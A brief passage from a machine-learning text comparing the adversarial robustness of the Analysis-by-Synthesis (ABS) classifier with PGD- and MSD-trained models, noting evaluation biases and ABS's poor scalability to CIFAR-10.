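ABS with rounding resisted the full set of attacks far better than models trained with PGD against one norm, but less well than models trained with MSD. The comparison is biased towards ABS because Schott and colleagues used a smaller ℓ2 budget and no random restarts, and tested ℓ0 changes instead of ℓ1 changes. Croce and Hein note that a stronger black-box attack has since lowered the measured ℓ0 robustness of ABS. ABS tries 8,000 starting points in each digit's model before refining the best one. Maini and colleagues left it out of their CIFAR-10 tests because it doesn't scale.
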